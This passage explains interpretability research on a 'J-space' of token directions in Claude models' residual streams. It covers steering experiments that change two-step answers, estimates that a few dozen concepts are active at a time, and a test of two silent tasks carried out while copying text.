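Here *h*ℓ,ₜ is the stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. Multiplying the unembedding by this matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that position or a later one.

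The researchers define the J-space as the set of all sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It is not a separate block of dimensions, because there are more of these directions than dimensions, and in the middle layers they span most of the stream.

Changing these directions changes the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8 when given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an equally strong "ant" component, it answered 6. Similar replacements produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on such questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment judgements.

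The J-space accounts for less than 10% of activation variance at any layer, beyond what random directions would explain, but it matters much more for reasoning than this share suggests. In one experiment, researchers split the vector for an unspoken intermediate concept into a J-space part, which held 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. Replacing the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 28%. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

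### How many concepts fit

The researchers estimated the number of active directions by reconstructing each activation from more and more of them, stopping when another direction improved the reconstruction no more than a random one would. The median was about 25 throughout the middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as "only a few dozen concepts at a time". The wording in the paper is more cautious, because several directions can represent a single concept.

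A second test used lists of 80 words. At each comma, the researchers counted how many list words were among the 25 strongest in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already processed were present across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. The number did not grow as the list continued. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few, including words that came later. The model was apparently representing the category "animal", which activates the directions for many animals at once.

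These limits may come from noise in the vector. Suppose a stream has length 1 and width 4,096, and 25 equally strong concepts share 10% of its squared length. Each concept has a strength of 0.063, while an inactive word with a random direction has a typical reading of 0.016. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, about three inactive words would appear at least as strong as an active concept. If 50 concepts shared the same 10%, about 200 inactive words would, and with 100 concepts, over 2,000 would.

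This is only a rough illustration, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's width and trained directions are not random. It suggests that a limit of a few dozen concepts could come from a lack of room in the residual stream, even if concepts could point in thousands of different directions. It also suggests that the measurement may undercount concepts, because a method that compares real directions with random ones can't detect concepts too weak to stand out from the noise.

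The researchers also note that their method finds only concepts with a single-token name, so it misses concepts such as "photosynthesis". It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of the lists make no sense to a human reader. An extension that reads four-token phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5, after the researchers rescaled the activations so that weak directions counted as much as strong ones. The rescaling prevents a direct comparison with the original 10%, but the share clearly depends on which concepts and which measure of variance the researchers use.

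### Two silent tasks

The same paper includes a direct test of concurrent tasks. The model copied an unrelated sentence while concentrating on either two subjects (such as citrus fruits and farm animals) or one subject and the calculation 3² − 2. At each copied token, the researchers checked whether words related to each silent task were among the ten strongest in the J-space.

| Silent tasks | Chance that one is present when the other is | Same chance if the tasks were independent |
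|---|---|---|
| Two subjects | 46% | 53% |
| A subject and a calculation | 9% | 29% |

The model could keep two subjects active at the same token with little sign of competition. A subject and a calculation almost never appeared at the same token, but both usually appeared in the J-space at some point while the model copied the sentence. In one example, fruit was there while the model copied part of "crookedly", and the answer to the calculation was there at the next word, "on". The calculation suffered most from sharing, with its answer appearing in 95% of trials when it was the only silent task and in 72% when the model had another silent task as well.

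This experiment is the closest of these to concurrent reasoning, because the model did the silent tasks while writing unrelated text. It suggests that a model can partly avoid competition between tasks by doing them at different positions, which an estimate of the free room at one position would not account for.

The result still doesn't identify what the two tasks compete for. A calculation that activates many number words could push "orange" off the list of the ten strongest words without weakening it in the stream. Measuring the strength of "orange" directly would avoid this. The calculation also needs several layers in sequence. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 became the strongest J-space word about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed about 8% later, and 49 became the strongest only in the final layers. A longer calculation at the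 same position could therefore run out of layers even if the stream had spare capacity.
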